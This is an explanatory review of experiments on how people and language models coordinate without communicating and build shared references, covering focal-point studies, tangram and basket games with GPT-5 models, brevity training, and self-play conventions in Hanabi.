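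*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) compared two accounts of how people coordinate without communicating. In cognitive hierarchy theory, a player starts from what people would choose without thinking, then works out the best response to that. In the theory of team reasoning, a player asks which rule would work best if both partners followed it. The rule might be to pick the only option of its kind, even if nobody particularly wants it.

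Their experiments, in Amsterdam and Nottingham, gave people lists of options with one of three instructions:

- "Pick" meant choosing an option, with no partner to consider.
- "Guess" meant guessing what a randomly paired participant would choose.
- "Coordinate" meant trying to choose the same option as a partner who was trying to do the same.

If people coordinate only by predicting what others would naturally choose, they should choose about the same things under "guess" and "coordinate". In Nottingham they nearly did, with average normalised scores of 1.98 and 2.18, compared with 1.20 under "pick". In Amsterdam, "guess" scored only 1.27, close to the 1.12 for "pick", while "coordinate" reached 1.85, so participants there seem to have used something other than prediction to coordinate. Bardsley and colleagues concluded that one experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other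 supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

A simpler possibility is that each player assumes the partner will choose at random and makes the best reply. In *Focal points revisited*, Bardsley and Ule (2017) designed new games to distinguish this explanation from team reasoning, and the results were inconsistent with players assuming a random partner.

### One signal, two opposite meanings

People can also work out what a signal means without having agreed on a code. In *Instantaneous Conventions*, Misyak, Noguchi and Chater (2016) had 22 students play a computer game with three boxes, each containing a banana or a scorpion. One player, the sender, could see inside the boxes and place white tokens on them. The receiver had axes for breaking the boxes open. Their shared goal was to get as many bananas as possible and avoid the scorpions, and they could communicate only with the tokens.

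With one banana and one token, senders put the token on the banana at least 95% of the time. With two bananas and two tokens, they marked both. But with two bananas, one scorpion and only one token, senders marked the scorpion 91% of the time. Marking the scorpion could win the receiver both bananas, whereas marking a banana would have identified only one.

This works only if the receiver knows that there are two bananas. On half the trials, both players could see shadows on the ground showing how many bananas and scorpions there were. On the other half, senders could see that a wall hid the shadows from the receiver, and they marked the scorpion only 48% of the time. Senders also changed their signal when the receiver had just one axe and so could open only one box. Marking a banana was enough in that case, and 68% of senders did so.

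Partners changed on every trial, so no pair had time to build a private code. The reversed signal was also the most common choice the first time the situation came up, which rules out gradual learning from success and failure.

In a second experiment, senders and receivers played on different days and never learned how they had done. Senders still marked the scorpion 56% of the time when that made sense, and 23% of the time when the wall was there. Receivers took the mark to mean a scorpion 45% of the time. People can therefore reverse a signal without feedback, but not very reliably. The first experiment showed another weakness. When the wall was there, about half the senders used the reversed signal even though the receiver lacked the fact needed to understand it.

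### What language models choose

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the questions Bardsley and colleagues had used, 14 from each city. Their main analysis covers seven models with publicly available weights: three versions of Meta's Llama 3 (70B), two of Alibaba's Qwen 2 (72B), and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

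When the researchers combined the answers of all seven models, the models agreed with one another more than people did under "pick". Under "coordinate", they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models from the same family agreed more with each other. The table gives average normalised scores for people and for two of the families. The "culture" columns show the effect of also telling the models to choose as a person from that city would.

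| Questions | Instruction | People | Llama | Llama, culture | Qwen | Qwen, culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam | Guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 2.58 | 1.82 | 3.00 |
| Amsterdam | Coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.59 | 1.92 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham | Pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 2.48 | 1.99 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham | Guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.47 | 2.11 | 2.58 |
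| Nottingham | Coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.14 | 2.31 |

People's scores rose sharply when they had a reason to match. Without the culture instruction, the models' scores barely changed, so most of their agreement came from giving similar answers even when they had no reason to match.

On some of the Nottingham questions, the models missed an answer that was obvious to people. When the options were to win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy, people trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly worse than the 2.8 they scored when they weren't asked to coordinate. When the options were the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list.

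More reasoning gave no clear benefit. Aharon and colleagues ran the two GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning levels, and scores sometimes fell as reasoning increased. GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option listed, which doesn't help if the partner sees the options in a different order. With the culture instruction and high reasoning, it often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the English football league. A partner who follows Nottingham football might also choose 1978, but choosing 2000 requires no local knowledge.

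The culture instruction improved scores overall, enough to match or surpass people in both cities. When asked to choose among five times of the week, the models split between two answers without the instruction. With it, they chose Saturday night almost every time, as most people had when guessing or coordinating, and scored 4.74 out of 5. Two other instructions, to choose the odd one out or to work through a list of ways an option can stand out, had little effect on the combined scores.

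It isn't clear which part of the culture instruction helped. Aharon and colleagues describe it as asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans, but in the "coordinate" version they told the model that it was from Nottingham and its partner was another human from Nottingham. In the ordinary prompt, they told it that its partner was another language model. The improvement could come from the city, the human partner, or the instruction to think about what such a person would like.

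Ballestero and colleagues also found strong agreement among models. In November 2025, they tested 16 models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and o4-mini, on the same twelve questions they gave people. Copies of the same model agreed 58% of the time when picking an answer and 72% when trying to match. Two different models trying to match agreed 52% of the time, well above the 31% for people.

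Models don't coordinate this well on every task. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found that leading models, including GPT-5.2, struggled to coordinate with independently developed agents even in very simple tasks, largely because they reasoned poorly about what their partners believed. Newer models have done much better. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (late November 2026), models wrote their strategies as computer code, and these strategies worked well with those from other model families. Both studies paired AI agents with other AI agents.

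### When the partner is a person

A high coordination index shows only that the members of a group agree with one another. In the earlier example, ten people split six, three and one, which gives them a score of 2.0. If ten copies of a model all choose the option that only one person chose, the copies score a perfect 5. But a person paired with a copy matches it one time in ten, which is 0.5 on the same scale, half the score expected from choosing at random.

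One Nottingham question offered the options Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to coordinate chose Florida by a large margin and scored 2.88. When Aharon and colleagues told the models to choose the odd one out, they almost always chose Ontario, the only option outside the United States. They scored 2.86, nearly the same as people did. A score of 2.88 means that two people match about 58% of the time. Since Florida was the most common answer, at most about 31% of people can have chosen Ontario, so a model that always chose Ontario would match a person no more often than that.

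Aharon and colleagues came closer to measuring this directly when they mixed human answers with those of GPT-oss-120B. Under the ordinary "coordinate" prompt, adding the model's answers lowered the human score by 0.87 on the Nottingham questions, from about 2.18 to 1.31. If half the answers in the mixture came from people, then a random pair is two people a quarter of the time, two model answers a quarter of the time, and one of each the other half:

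1.31 = ¼ × 2.18 + ¼ × (model with model) + ½ × (person with model)

The model's score with itself can't be much below 1, the score for random choice, so the score for a person with the model is at most about 1.0. GPT-oss-120B therefore matched people on these questions no more often than chance, and probably less often, since it almost certainly agreed with itself more often than chance. For Amsterdam, where the drop was 0.54, the same calculation gives at most 1.2. With the culture instruction, the drop shrank to 0.49 in Nottingham and 0.09 in Amsterdam.

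This is a harsh test because the ordinary prompt told the model it was playing with another language model, so it had no reason to aim for the answer a human would give.

The results from Ballestero and colleagues are more encouraging. They paired people only with people and models only with models, but they list the most common answers from each, which is enough to estimate how often a person and a model would match. For car makers, 47% of people trying to match said Ford and 23% said Toyota, while 2% of the model responses were Ford and 98% were Toyota. A person and a model would therefore match about 23% of the time (0.47 × 0.02 + 0.23 × 0.98). The table gives estimates for six of the twelve questions.

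| Question | Top human answer | Top model answer | Person with model | Person with person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | Rose | Rose | 80% | 71% |
| Colour | Blue | Blue | 54% | 45% |
| Letter | A | E | 37% | 54% |
| Car maker | Ford | Toyota | 23% | 30% |
| Month | November | January | 16% | 22% |
| Disease | Cancer | Influenza | 12% | 29% |

Across all twelve questions, a person and a model would give the same answer an estimated 30% of the time, compared with 32% for two people. The estimate for two people is close to the measured 31%, so using only the most common answers has little effect on accuracy. The models therefore matched people about as often as people matched one another, but much less often than the models matched each other.

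Results varied widely between questions. When models and people had the same top answer, a person coordinated better with a model than with another person, because the model gave that answer more reliably. The top answers differed on eight of the twelve questions, and on those the models' reliability usually made coordination worse. Some of these differences arose because the models lacked background that people shared, such as the fact that it was November. Others seem to reflect different ideas of what stands out. For example, half the model responses gave the letter E, the most common in English text, while 73% of people gave A.

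A model that always gave the most common human answer would have matched a person 49% of the time, more often than people match each other. As in the other study, though, the models were trying to match another language model. In a separate test, Ballestero and colleagues told them that the other player was "another person". The models mentioned a human partner more in their reasoning, but the rate at which copies of the same model agreed rose by less than one percentage point. This doesn't show whether their answers moved towards human ones, because copies can agree just as often on a different answer.

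Models have also played against recorded human choices in a game where the players' interests partly conflict. In the Bargaining Table, a blue player and an orange player each have a square on a nine-by-nine board scattered with disks of different values. Each player separately assigns every disk to one of the two players. If both assign a disk to the same player, that player gets its value; otherwise, both lose 20% of that value.

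In 2020, Dor Mizrahi and colleagues collected choices from 93 university students. Aharon and colleagues later had the GPT-oss models play blue against those choices. The table shows total points across ten games and includes two fixed strategies for comparison, claiming every disk and giving each disk to the nearest player.

| Blue player | Blue's points | Human orange player's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
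| Another person | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.5 | 18.8 | 47.3 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 28.5 | 32.0 | 60.6 |
| Claims every disk | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| Gives each disk to the nearest player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |

People and GPT-oss-120B both earned more when paired with each other than people did when paired with another person. The smaller model earned as much as the larger one, but its human partners earned about 13 fewer points than the larger model's did. As with the word lists, more reasoning didn't help.

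In the game, both players can see the distances on the board, whereas the Nottingham questions often lacked a shared visible cue. Neither player has to know what the other finds memorable or which country they live in. The nearest-player rule uses only these distances, and it did better than either model.

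## Do a person and an AI system develop shared references?

Partners who can talk can settle on a name for something and reuse it, so they don't have to guess the same answer separately. Two people do this in games where they describe tangram figures to each other. When researchers had people play the same kind of game with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, the human-AI pairs gained much less from their shared history than human pairs did. A smaller model did better with people after university researchers trained it to prefer short descriptions that worked.

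### Fifty rounds with GPT-5

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of pairs: two people, two copies of GPT-5, and a person with GPT-5. The researchers ran the model in October 2025 on its low reasoning setting and kept results from 109 students. Each pair played 50 rounds with ten tangram figures, and every figure came up once in each of five blocks. The partners took turns as director. The director wrote one description, the matcher picked a figure without replying, and both then saw the target and the matcher's choice. The researchers didn't tell the students whether their partner was human, but 83% of those playing with GPT-5 believed it was an AI.

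| | Two people | Person and GPT-5 | Two copies of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first block to last | 81% to 93% | 54% to about 70% | 56% to 99% |
| Words per description | 20 to 6 | about 30 at the end | 58 to 56 |
| Descriptions using only an analogy | 68% | 24% | 5% |
| Descriptions using only geometry | 12% | 23% | 38% |
| Descriptions using both | 13% | 52% | 57% |

Jones and colleagues also measured lexical overlap, which is how much a description repeats the words of the previous description of the same figure. It rose from about 0.23 to 0.43 in human pairs, but only to 0.3 in mixed pairs. The two copies of GPT-5 ended at about twice the level of the human pairs.

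These overlap figures make people look less consistent than they were. Jones and colleagues divided the number of words two descriptions shared by the number of distinct words across both. If a director says "leaping dancer with diamond head" and later just "leaping dancer", the overlap is two words out of five, or 0.4, even though the second description adds no new words. Shortening descriptions therefore lowered people's scores, but it had little effect on the scores of the GPT-5 copies, which hardly shortened theirs.

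The AI pairs learned during the game. They began at 56%, so one copy of GPT-5 did not automatically understand another, but they reached 86% by the second block. Jones and colleagues point out that a language model can look back at any earlier text in the conversation, potentially without error. When a director repeats a 56-word description almost unchanged, the matcher can find the earlier version and check which figure it meant. The pair can then refer to the figure reliably, but with a description that few people would want to read or try to remember.

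Other models have done worse. *TRACE* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhao and Conwell that tested GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on tangrams. Human pairs improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds, but the AI pairs did not develop shared names to a comparable extent.

When students were paired with GPT-5, they often proposed a short name for a figure that GPT-5 didn't adopt. Directors, the partners who described the figures, generally reused more of the previous description of a figure if it had worked than if it had failed. When GPT-5 described figures to a person, however, success made no significant difference. Students wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to one another, which may have slowed their own move to short names.

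### A prompt for short, humanlike descriptions

GPT-5 may have written long geometric descriptions only because nobody had asked for anything else, in which case a better prompt could fix the problem. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told the model to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. A description might start as "leaping dancer" followed by a list of triangles and limbs, and end as just "leaping dancer". The researchers collected 39 games with this version of GPT-5, 39 with the original version and 32 between two people.

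The new prompt made messages in the mixed pairs about as short as those between people, and 53% of the descriptions were pure analogies. Accuracy improved slightly over the original prompt, but both accuracy and lexical overlap stayed well below those of human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt wrote short messages and had high accuracy and high overlap.

Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need a "shared interpretative stance", meaning they must see the figures in similar enough ways to build on each other's descriptions. Two copies of a model have this because they share their training. A person and a model may not, so a name that works for one may not help the other identify the figure. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025) offers some evidence for this. It gave models transcripts of human tangram games and had them pick out the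 figures. The errors of the openly available models it tested corresponded poorly, trial by trial, with people's errors on the same transcripts.

But differing interpretations can't be the whole explanation. Two copies of GPT-5 should then have understood each other from the start, but in the first experiment they got only 56% right in the first block. The model seems to have had trouble with the figures themselves, either describing them distinctively or recognising them from a description. Unlike a person paired with a copy, two copies could get past this by repeating long descriptions exactly.

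The prompt may also have made the game harder for human partners. Jones and colleagues refined it by running games between copies of GPT-5, so the short names it produced had to work only for another GPT-5. The prompt also called for brevity from the start. People usually wait to shorten their descriptions until their partner has shown understanding, and a director who is brief before then gives the partner less information.

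With the new prompt, the students couldn't reliably tell that GPT-5 wasn't human, and 59% took it for a human, which is no different from chance. The figure was 12% with the original prompt and 84% for actual humans.

### Baskets and free conversation

Jones and colleagues' matchers could only click, so they had no way to ask a question or suggest a better name. Zeng, Li and colleagues (January 2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, let both partners write as much as they liked. The director saw twelve pictures of baskets in a certain order, and the matcher had to find the same baskets in a larger set and put them in that order. Each pair did this four times, keeping the same roles but with the baskets in a new order each time. The researchers used GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off so that it would reply quickly. Participants knew that their partner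 could be a human or an AI, but not which.

The 89 pairs covered all four combinations of roles.

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in first round | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | lowest of the four | −1.1 points (no clear trend) |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | about 90% | −5.3 points |

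People who directed other people behaved much as they do with tangrams. By the third round, one pair had agreed on "scary rodent" for a basket, and the matcher had supplied some of the words. Another pair called a difficult basket "the one we worked hard on last time".

When GPT-5.2 directed a person, the first round went well because long descriptions can work without shared history. Later, the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order or described the wrong basket. In the first two rounds of one game, the person asked about the band around a bucket-shaped basket and found the right one both times. In the third round, the model described a basket with a cat's head when it should have described the bucket. In the fourth, it described a basket the person had already placed. When the person pointed this out, the model replied "Got it" but said the basket was correct for the current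 position.

GPT-5.2 also kept adding new words to descriptions that had already worked. Human matchers had less to recognise with each round, and some who had asked questions early on gave up asking.

Pairs with a human director and a GPT-5.2 matcher used the most words and turns, and much of their talk was confirmation. Human matchers usually answered "ok" or "got it", while GPT-5.2 tended to repeat the whole description and ask whether it had the right basket, even when no other basket fitted. In terms of the grounding criterion, it required the same amount of evidence every time, no matter how obvious the basket was or how often the pair had placed it before.

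For example, one director described a basket as a rabbit looking into the camera. The model placed it and asked whether it had little feet and a pink nose. In the next round, the director mentioned the rabbit's red eyes, and the model asked about the feet again. In the third round, the director mentioned both the eyes and the feet, and the model asked nothing. In the fourth, the director mentioned only the feet, but the model mentioned the red eyes again when it confirmed the choice. The director had adopted the model's wording, but the two never shortened their description to "the rabbit with feet".

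People may make this accommodation more readily for a machine than for another person. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) cites experiments from 2011 in which people copied a partner's word choices more when they believed the partner was a computer. Those participants expected computers to be limited, so the effect may be weaker when people think a system understands ordinary language. In a puzzle task that Microsoft researchers ran with GPT-4.1, people still adopted the model's expressions more often than it adopted theirs.

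### Was the model missing its memory of earlier rounds?

Two copies of GPT-5 got better over time, but two copies of the newer GPT-5.2 got worse. To find out why, members of both teams ran a joint follow-up in June 2026, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). They tested pairs of GPT-5.2 and pairs of the newer GPT-5.5 on five rounds of the basket task. They also corrected a problem in the original program.

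The original program gave the model the full text of earlier rounds, but put the picture of the current baskets before this text, right after the instructions. By the fourth round, three rounds of conversation about baskets in other orders could separate that picture from the message the model had to write. The model could also read an old description without seeing the picture that went with it.

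In the corrected version, the researchers kept each past round's conversation together with a picture of the results, which marked every position green or red. They put the current baskets last, under a label with the round number. They also gave the matcher one picture of the baskets it had placed and those still available, with a written reminder of which positions were empty.

With these changes, accuracy stayed high. GPT-5.2 got 92.5% right in the fifth round even when it was under pressure to be brief. In the original study, two copies of GPT-5.2 had fallen from 92% in the first round to 77% in the fourth. Most of that decline therefore seems to have come from how the program presented the pictures, so it is weak evidence about whether the model can use what it shares with a partner.

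It's harder to say how much of the decline came from missing memory. The researchers kept the old pictures, moved the current one, added feedback and improved the matcher's view all at once, and any of these changes could have helped. For instance, a director who describes baskets in last round's order may have plenty of memory but be using the wrong part of it.

In the original study, Zeng, Li and colleagues also tried GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched on, in one or two games per setting. Two copies of the model placed 92% to 100% of the baskets correctly in the fourth round, even though the program hadn't been corrected. The researchers saw no evidence of common ground in this because accuracy didn't climb steadily. But these pairs had started at 92% or 100%, which is at most one mistake in twelve baskets, so they had almost no room to improve. The small number of games makes the comparison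 weak, but it suggests that a model with time to reason could partly make up for the badly placed pictures.

The follow-up didn't include people, so nobody has rerun the condition with the steepest decline, where GPT-5.2 directed a human matcher. Some of GPT-5.2's errors in that condition look like the same problem, since a director that loses track of the current picture will describe the wrong basket or use the wrong order. The correction might also stop the model from inventing new descriptions, because it could match each old description to its basket.

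Yet two copies of GPT-5.2 had kept reusing their old words under the same faulty program. This may be because an AI matcher repeated each description in full, so it appeared twice in the conversation, while a human matcher just typed "done".

The wordiness is easier to judge, because it survived the correction.

### Models shorten when told to

Zeng, Paige and colleagues ran 40 games between copies of the same model, with two kinds of prompt. The implicit prompt gave general principles of good conversation, such as "be concise but informative". In the explicit prompt, they told the director to be as short as possible and to use only one or two words in later rounds, explaining that the partner would have to wait half a second for every character.

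| Model | Average words per round, implicit prompt | Average words per round, explicit prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,251 | about 465 |
| GPT-5.5 | 710 | about 173 |

With the implicit prompt, both models placed the baskets accurately but kept describing them in full, and their messages shortened only slightly from round to round. With the explicit prompt, GPT-5.5's messages looked very much like the human pattern. Its descriptions of all twelve baskets totaled 59 words in the first round and 33 in the fifth, fewer than three words per basket. By then it was reusing all of its previous words, as in "tall cylinder" and "bunny red eye", and the pairs got 97.5% of the baskets right.

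This resolves part of the disagreement between the two original studies. Jones and colleagues also found that two copies of GPT-5 barely shortened their messages under the ordinary prompt, and used short names only when the researchers asked for them. The results are now consistent for models talking to copies of themselves. GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 could all use short, stable names but did not start doing so without being asked.

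Zeng, Paige and colleagues conclude that the models failed to infer the need for efficiency from the interaction, but there may not have been such a need. Long descriptions take people time and effort to type and read. A model playing with its own copy has no such reason to be brief, and the implicit prompt didn't include one. The explicit prompt did, but it also gave direct orders about length, so the experiment can't show whether knowing the reason would have been enough.

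The implicit prompt also encouraged some of the behaviour that the researchers criticise. Under this prompt, the director had to get the matcher to confirm each placement before moving on, and the matcher had to draft a question about the basket in its notes before every message, even if it saw only one possible match. The prompt reproduces the design of the January study, so some of the excessive confirmation there may have come from the model following instructions. Those instructions probably don't explain all of the wordiness. When Zeng, Li and colleagues removed the detailed rules about communication and reasoning, pairs of GPT-5.2 remained long-winded, although again they ran two games at most.

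A model told to be brief may cut a word its partner needs. In some of the less accurate games, directors settled on names like "dark round basket" when several baskets were dark and round. People avoid this by shortening a description after it has worked and lengthening it after a mistake. The explicit prompt allowed longer descriptions if the partner kept making mistakes, but otherwise based length on the round number.

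### Do the shared words depend on the partner?

Two partners may use the same words for a figure because they agreed on them or because each would have used them anyway. The second explanation is especially likely for two copies of one model. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, June 2026) tested for this by creating pairs that had never played together.

They started with 42 recorded conversations between people playing a tangram game, and had 45 pairs of GPT-5 play a version of the same game. They then built what they call pseudo-dyads. For each round in one real pair's game, they looked for a round in another pair's game that met these conditions:

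- Both rounds were about the same figure.
- They came at nearly the same point in the two games, never more than two rounds apart.
- They had a similar number of turns and usually the same outcome, though the researchers relaxed these conditions if they couldn't find a match.

They then formed artificial pairs by matching a speaker from one pair with a speaker from another, and compared the two speakers' words. Both speakers had experience with the figure, but not with each other. Suppose one pair calls a figure "the batman" and another calls it "the cape". Partners will share many words, but speakers from different pairs will share few. If partners' words overlap no more than those of the artificial pairs, we can't attribute the overlap to their shared history.

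When people had played together, about one turn in five contained an expression that both partners used. Such turns were rare in artificial pairs, whose members had not played together. The odds were nearly seven times higher in the real pairs. Copies of GPT-5 shared expressions about equally often whether or not they had played together. The average share of such turns was 97.9% in real pairs and 98.2% in artificial ones.

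Message length explains part of this result. GPT-5 used about 59 words per turn and people about seven. If each word had a 5% chance of belonging to an expression the partner also uses, a seven-word turn would contain at least one such word 30% of the time (1 − 0.95⁷), and a 59-word turn 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). With messages that long, the measure can barely rise when partners share a history.

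Wang and colleagues recognise this ceiling. They also tracked how much wording partners shared over the course of a game. In the middle rounds, real pairs of GPT-5 shared modestly more than artificial pairs. The difference for people was much larger and lasted longer.

The copies of GPT-5 also had few chances to form a habit. The researchers ended a game as soon as a director gave away the label that identified the target, so the AI games averaged 20 rounds and the human games 78. Each figure came up an average of 1.72 times per AI game, or less than one repetition. Wang and colleagues reply that people already shorten their descriptions at the first repetition, while GPT-5's change little. This is evidence that people adapt faster, but it is little evidence of what GPT-5 would do after ten repetitions.

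The control is consistent with GPT-5 making some use of its history. In Jones and colleagues' game, two copies went from 56% to 99% accuracy, which they could hardly have done without using earlier rounds. They may have learned which figure a description meant without changing the description. Wang and colleagues' pairs got 95% right overall and failed more often towards the end, so there was little improvement of that kind to find.

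Still, the control explains why high overlap between two AI systems is a poor guide to how they would do with people. Two copies of GPT-5 can rely on the vocabulary they already share, but a person and GPT-5 start with different vocabularies and have to develop common words during the conversation.

### Rewarding the shortest description that works

Before these studies, researchers had found that models could often follow a human partner's descriptions as they got shorter, but didn't shorten their own. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, tried to train a model to shorten its descriptions. They mainly used the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an openly available Google model. One copy acted as director and another as matcher in games with four pictures, either photographs or tangrams.

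The training went as follows:

1. The director model writes four different descriptions of the target picture, based on the game so far.
2. The matcher model reads each description and guesses a picture.
3. The program finds the shortest description that led to a correct guess.
4. It pairs that description with each of the others that was longer or led to a wrong guess, and marks the short successful one as the better of the two.
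5. It picks one of the four descriptions at random, adds it and the matcher's guess to the history, and goes on to the next target, for 20 trials in all.
6. After hundreds of such games, the researchers adjust the director so that it becomes more likely to write the better description in each pair.

For example, suppose the four descriptions have two, five, six and nine words, and the matcher guesses correctly only from those with five and nine. The five-word description is the best because it is the shorter of the two that led to a correct guess.

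Hawkins and colleagues' model of human speakers requires a number that sets how much brevity matters. Vaduguru and colleagues' method does not require one because it uses length only to choose among descriptions that succeed.

The director's descriptions get shorter over time because the matcher has access to the earlier rounds. At the start, "the man in red" may lead to a wrong guess, and only a full sentence works. Once the matcher has seen which picture that sentence meant, "the man in red" may be enough, and the director learns to use the shorter description. The method doesn't directly reward shortening over time, because it never compares a description with one from an earlier round.

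The researchers also showed the pictures a second time, in a different order, before each guess. Otherwise, the matcher could have found the old description in the history and copied the letter of the picture that went with it, without looking at the pictures.

They then tested the trained director with human matchers, who saw its description, clicked on a picture and learned whether they were right. The games included 63 with photographs and 60 with tangrams. During a photograph game, descriptions became 41% shorter and the matchers' success rose by 16%. With tangrams, descriptions became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. These figures come from the paper's introduction. Its abstract and that of the version published in July 2026 (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2026) both give a 15% rise in success, without saying which pictures it refers to.

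By the end of a game, people also responded faster to this director than to the comparison directors, probably in part because shorter messages take less time to read.

The director dropped words much as people do. In one game it first mentioned a figure's "triangle tail" and later left the tail out without confusing the matcher. In another, two of the photographs showed kites, and it settled on a name that didn't mention kites because the word fit both.

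To see whether both parts of the reward were necessary, the researchers trained other directors on only one of them:

- A director trained only on success was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by another 7% during the game.
- A director trained only on brevity wrote short messages that didn't work. In photograph games with GPT-5-mini as the matcher, accuracy fell nearly to chance, which is one in four.

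The brevity-only director went wrong in a similar way to the directors who ended up with "dark round basket". They were all under pressure to keep names short, but the length of a name had too little connection to whether it worked.

The tangram results also bear on Jones and colleagues' idea that people and models see the figures differently. Vaduguru and colleagues describe their method as needing no additional human data, which is true of the simulated games. But Gemma's first descriptions of tangrams were too alike to use, so the researchers had already trained the part of the model that processes images on descriptions people had written for other tangram games. This training gave the director some information about how people see such figures before the simulated games began.

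That knowledge wasn't enough by itself, because a version that had it but wasn't trained on success and cost did not adapt in the same way. The study doesn't show whether that training would have been enough without the knowledge.

### Learning from television scripts

A few months earlier, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, had used human examples to teach models to shorten repeated references. They used software to search 2,000 television series scripts for places where characters mentioned something a second time with a shorter phrase. From these they made about 21,000 pairs, each with a better and a worse continuation.

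Roughly half of the pairs trained the model to prefer the short phrase when something came up again. The other half trained it to prefer the full phrase at first mention, so it wouldn't use a short name before the partner could know what the name meant. The researchers also had the model write a special marker before referring to something it had already mentioned.

The trained models played a word game as the director, describing one of four everyday objects without using its name. They couldn't call a dustpan a pan, for example. GPT-4o-mini acted as the matcher, and each object came up six times. Google's Gemma 2 (9B) shortened its descriptions by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B) by 14%, from 48 to 42. Accuracy rose as the descriptions got shorter. Without the training, the same models, along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, did not become more efficient and often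 wrote more as the game went on. Prompts and examples didn't help much.

People's descriptions shrank to 17 characters in the same game, excluding the 35.5% of human directors who kept changing theirs, some of whom thought the instructions required it. Vaduguru and colleagues saw the same split in their human games, where 9 of 30 directors with photographs and 6 of 12 with tangrams kept writing long, changing descriptions. People who do this are also harder to understand, and their matchers took longer to respond. Quick agreement on a short name is therefore common among people, but a model that lacks this pattern still behaves like some human directors.

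The percentages from the two training studies aren't directly comparable because the models, games and matchers all differed. The training methods differed too. Hua and colleagues taught their models how phrases get shorter in human dialogue, and acknowledge that the models don't weigh effort against usefulness as people do. Vaduguru and colleagues instead based their training on whether a listener understood, which Hua and colleagues' training didn't take into account. Of the two methods, researchers tested only Vaduguru and colleagues' with human matchers.

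In both studies, though, the model gave all the descriptions. A human matcher could show that a name had failed by clicking wrongly but couldn't suggest a better one, whereas Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs' matchers could.

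## What happens when an AI partner has learned different conventions of play?

Partners also need to know what each other's moves mean. An AI system that learns a game by playing with copies of itself can develop efficient signals that a person joining it has no way of knowing. In the card game Hanabi, one such system averaged 24 points out of 25 with a copy of itself and about 9 with people. Newer agents do much better with bots that imitate human players, especially when the agents know which conventions those players follow.

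### How self-play produces private conventions

In self-play, a program controls both players, and a learning algorithm reinforces whatever raises their joint score. Suppose that in the card game Hanabi, one copy happens to hint "red" slightly more often when its partner's newest card is safe to play. The other copy then scores better by playing its newest card after that hint, which makes the hint more useful and strengthens the habit. Another training run could just as easily end with a different code. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) mentions Hanabi agents that hinted "red" or "yellow" to signal that the newest card was playable, which no person would immediately understand.

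Self-play works well in chess and Go, where an opponent's unexpected move is usually a mistake that helps the agent, but in a cooperative game a partner's unexpected move hurts both players.

Zero-shot coordination means working well with a partner you have never met. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They earn points only if they pull the same lever. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. The levers have no labels that could help the players choose the same one.

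Suppose two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. A match earns 1 point on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the odd one. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and earns 1 point every time with its copy. An agent from another training run has no reason to settle on the same lever, so the two match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would have earned 0.9 if both had pulled the odd lever, but agents trained by self-play never settle on it because it earns less with a copy than any of the others.

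Other-Play changes what the agents try to maximise:

Self-play: choose π₁ and π₂ to maximise J(π₁, π₂)

Other-Play: choose π₁ and π₂ to maximise the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ in Φ

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, and J is their expected joint score. Each φ is a relabelling of the game that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged, and Φ is the set of all such relabellings. The agent therefore looks for a strategy that still works when its partner uses the same kind of strategy with different labels.

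If the strategy is "pull lever 3", a partner whose levers have been relabelled is equally likely to pull any of the nine interchangeable levers, so the average score is 0.11. If the strategy is "pull the odd lever", relabelling doesn't change which lever the partner pulls, so the score is 0.9.

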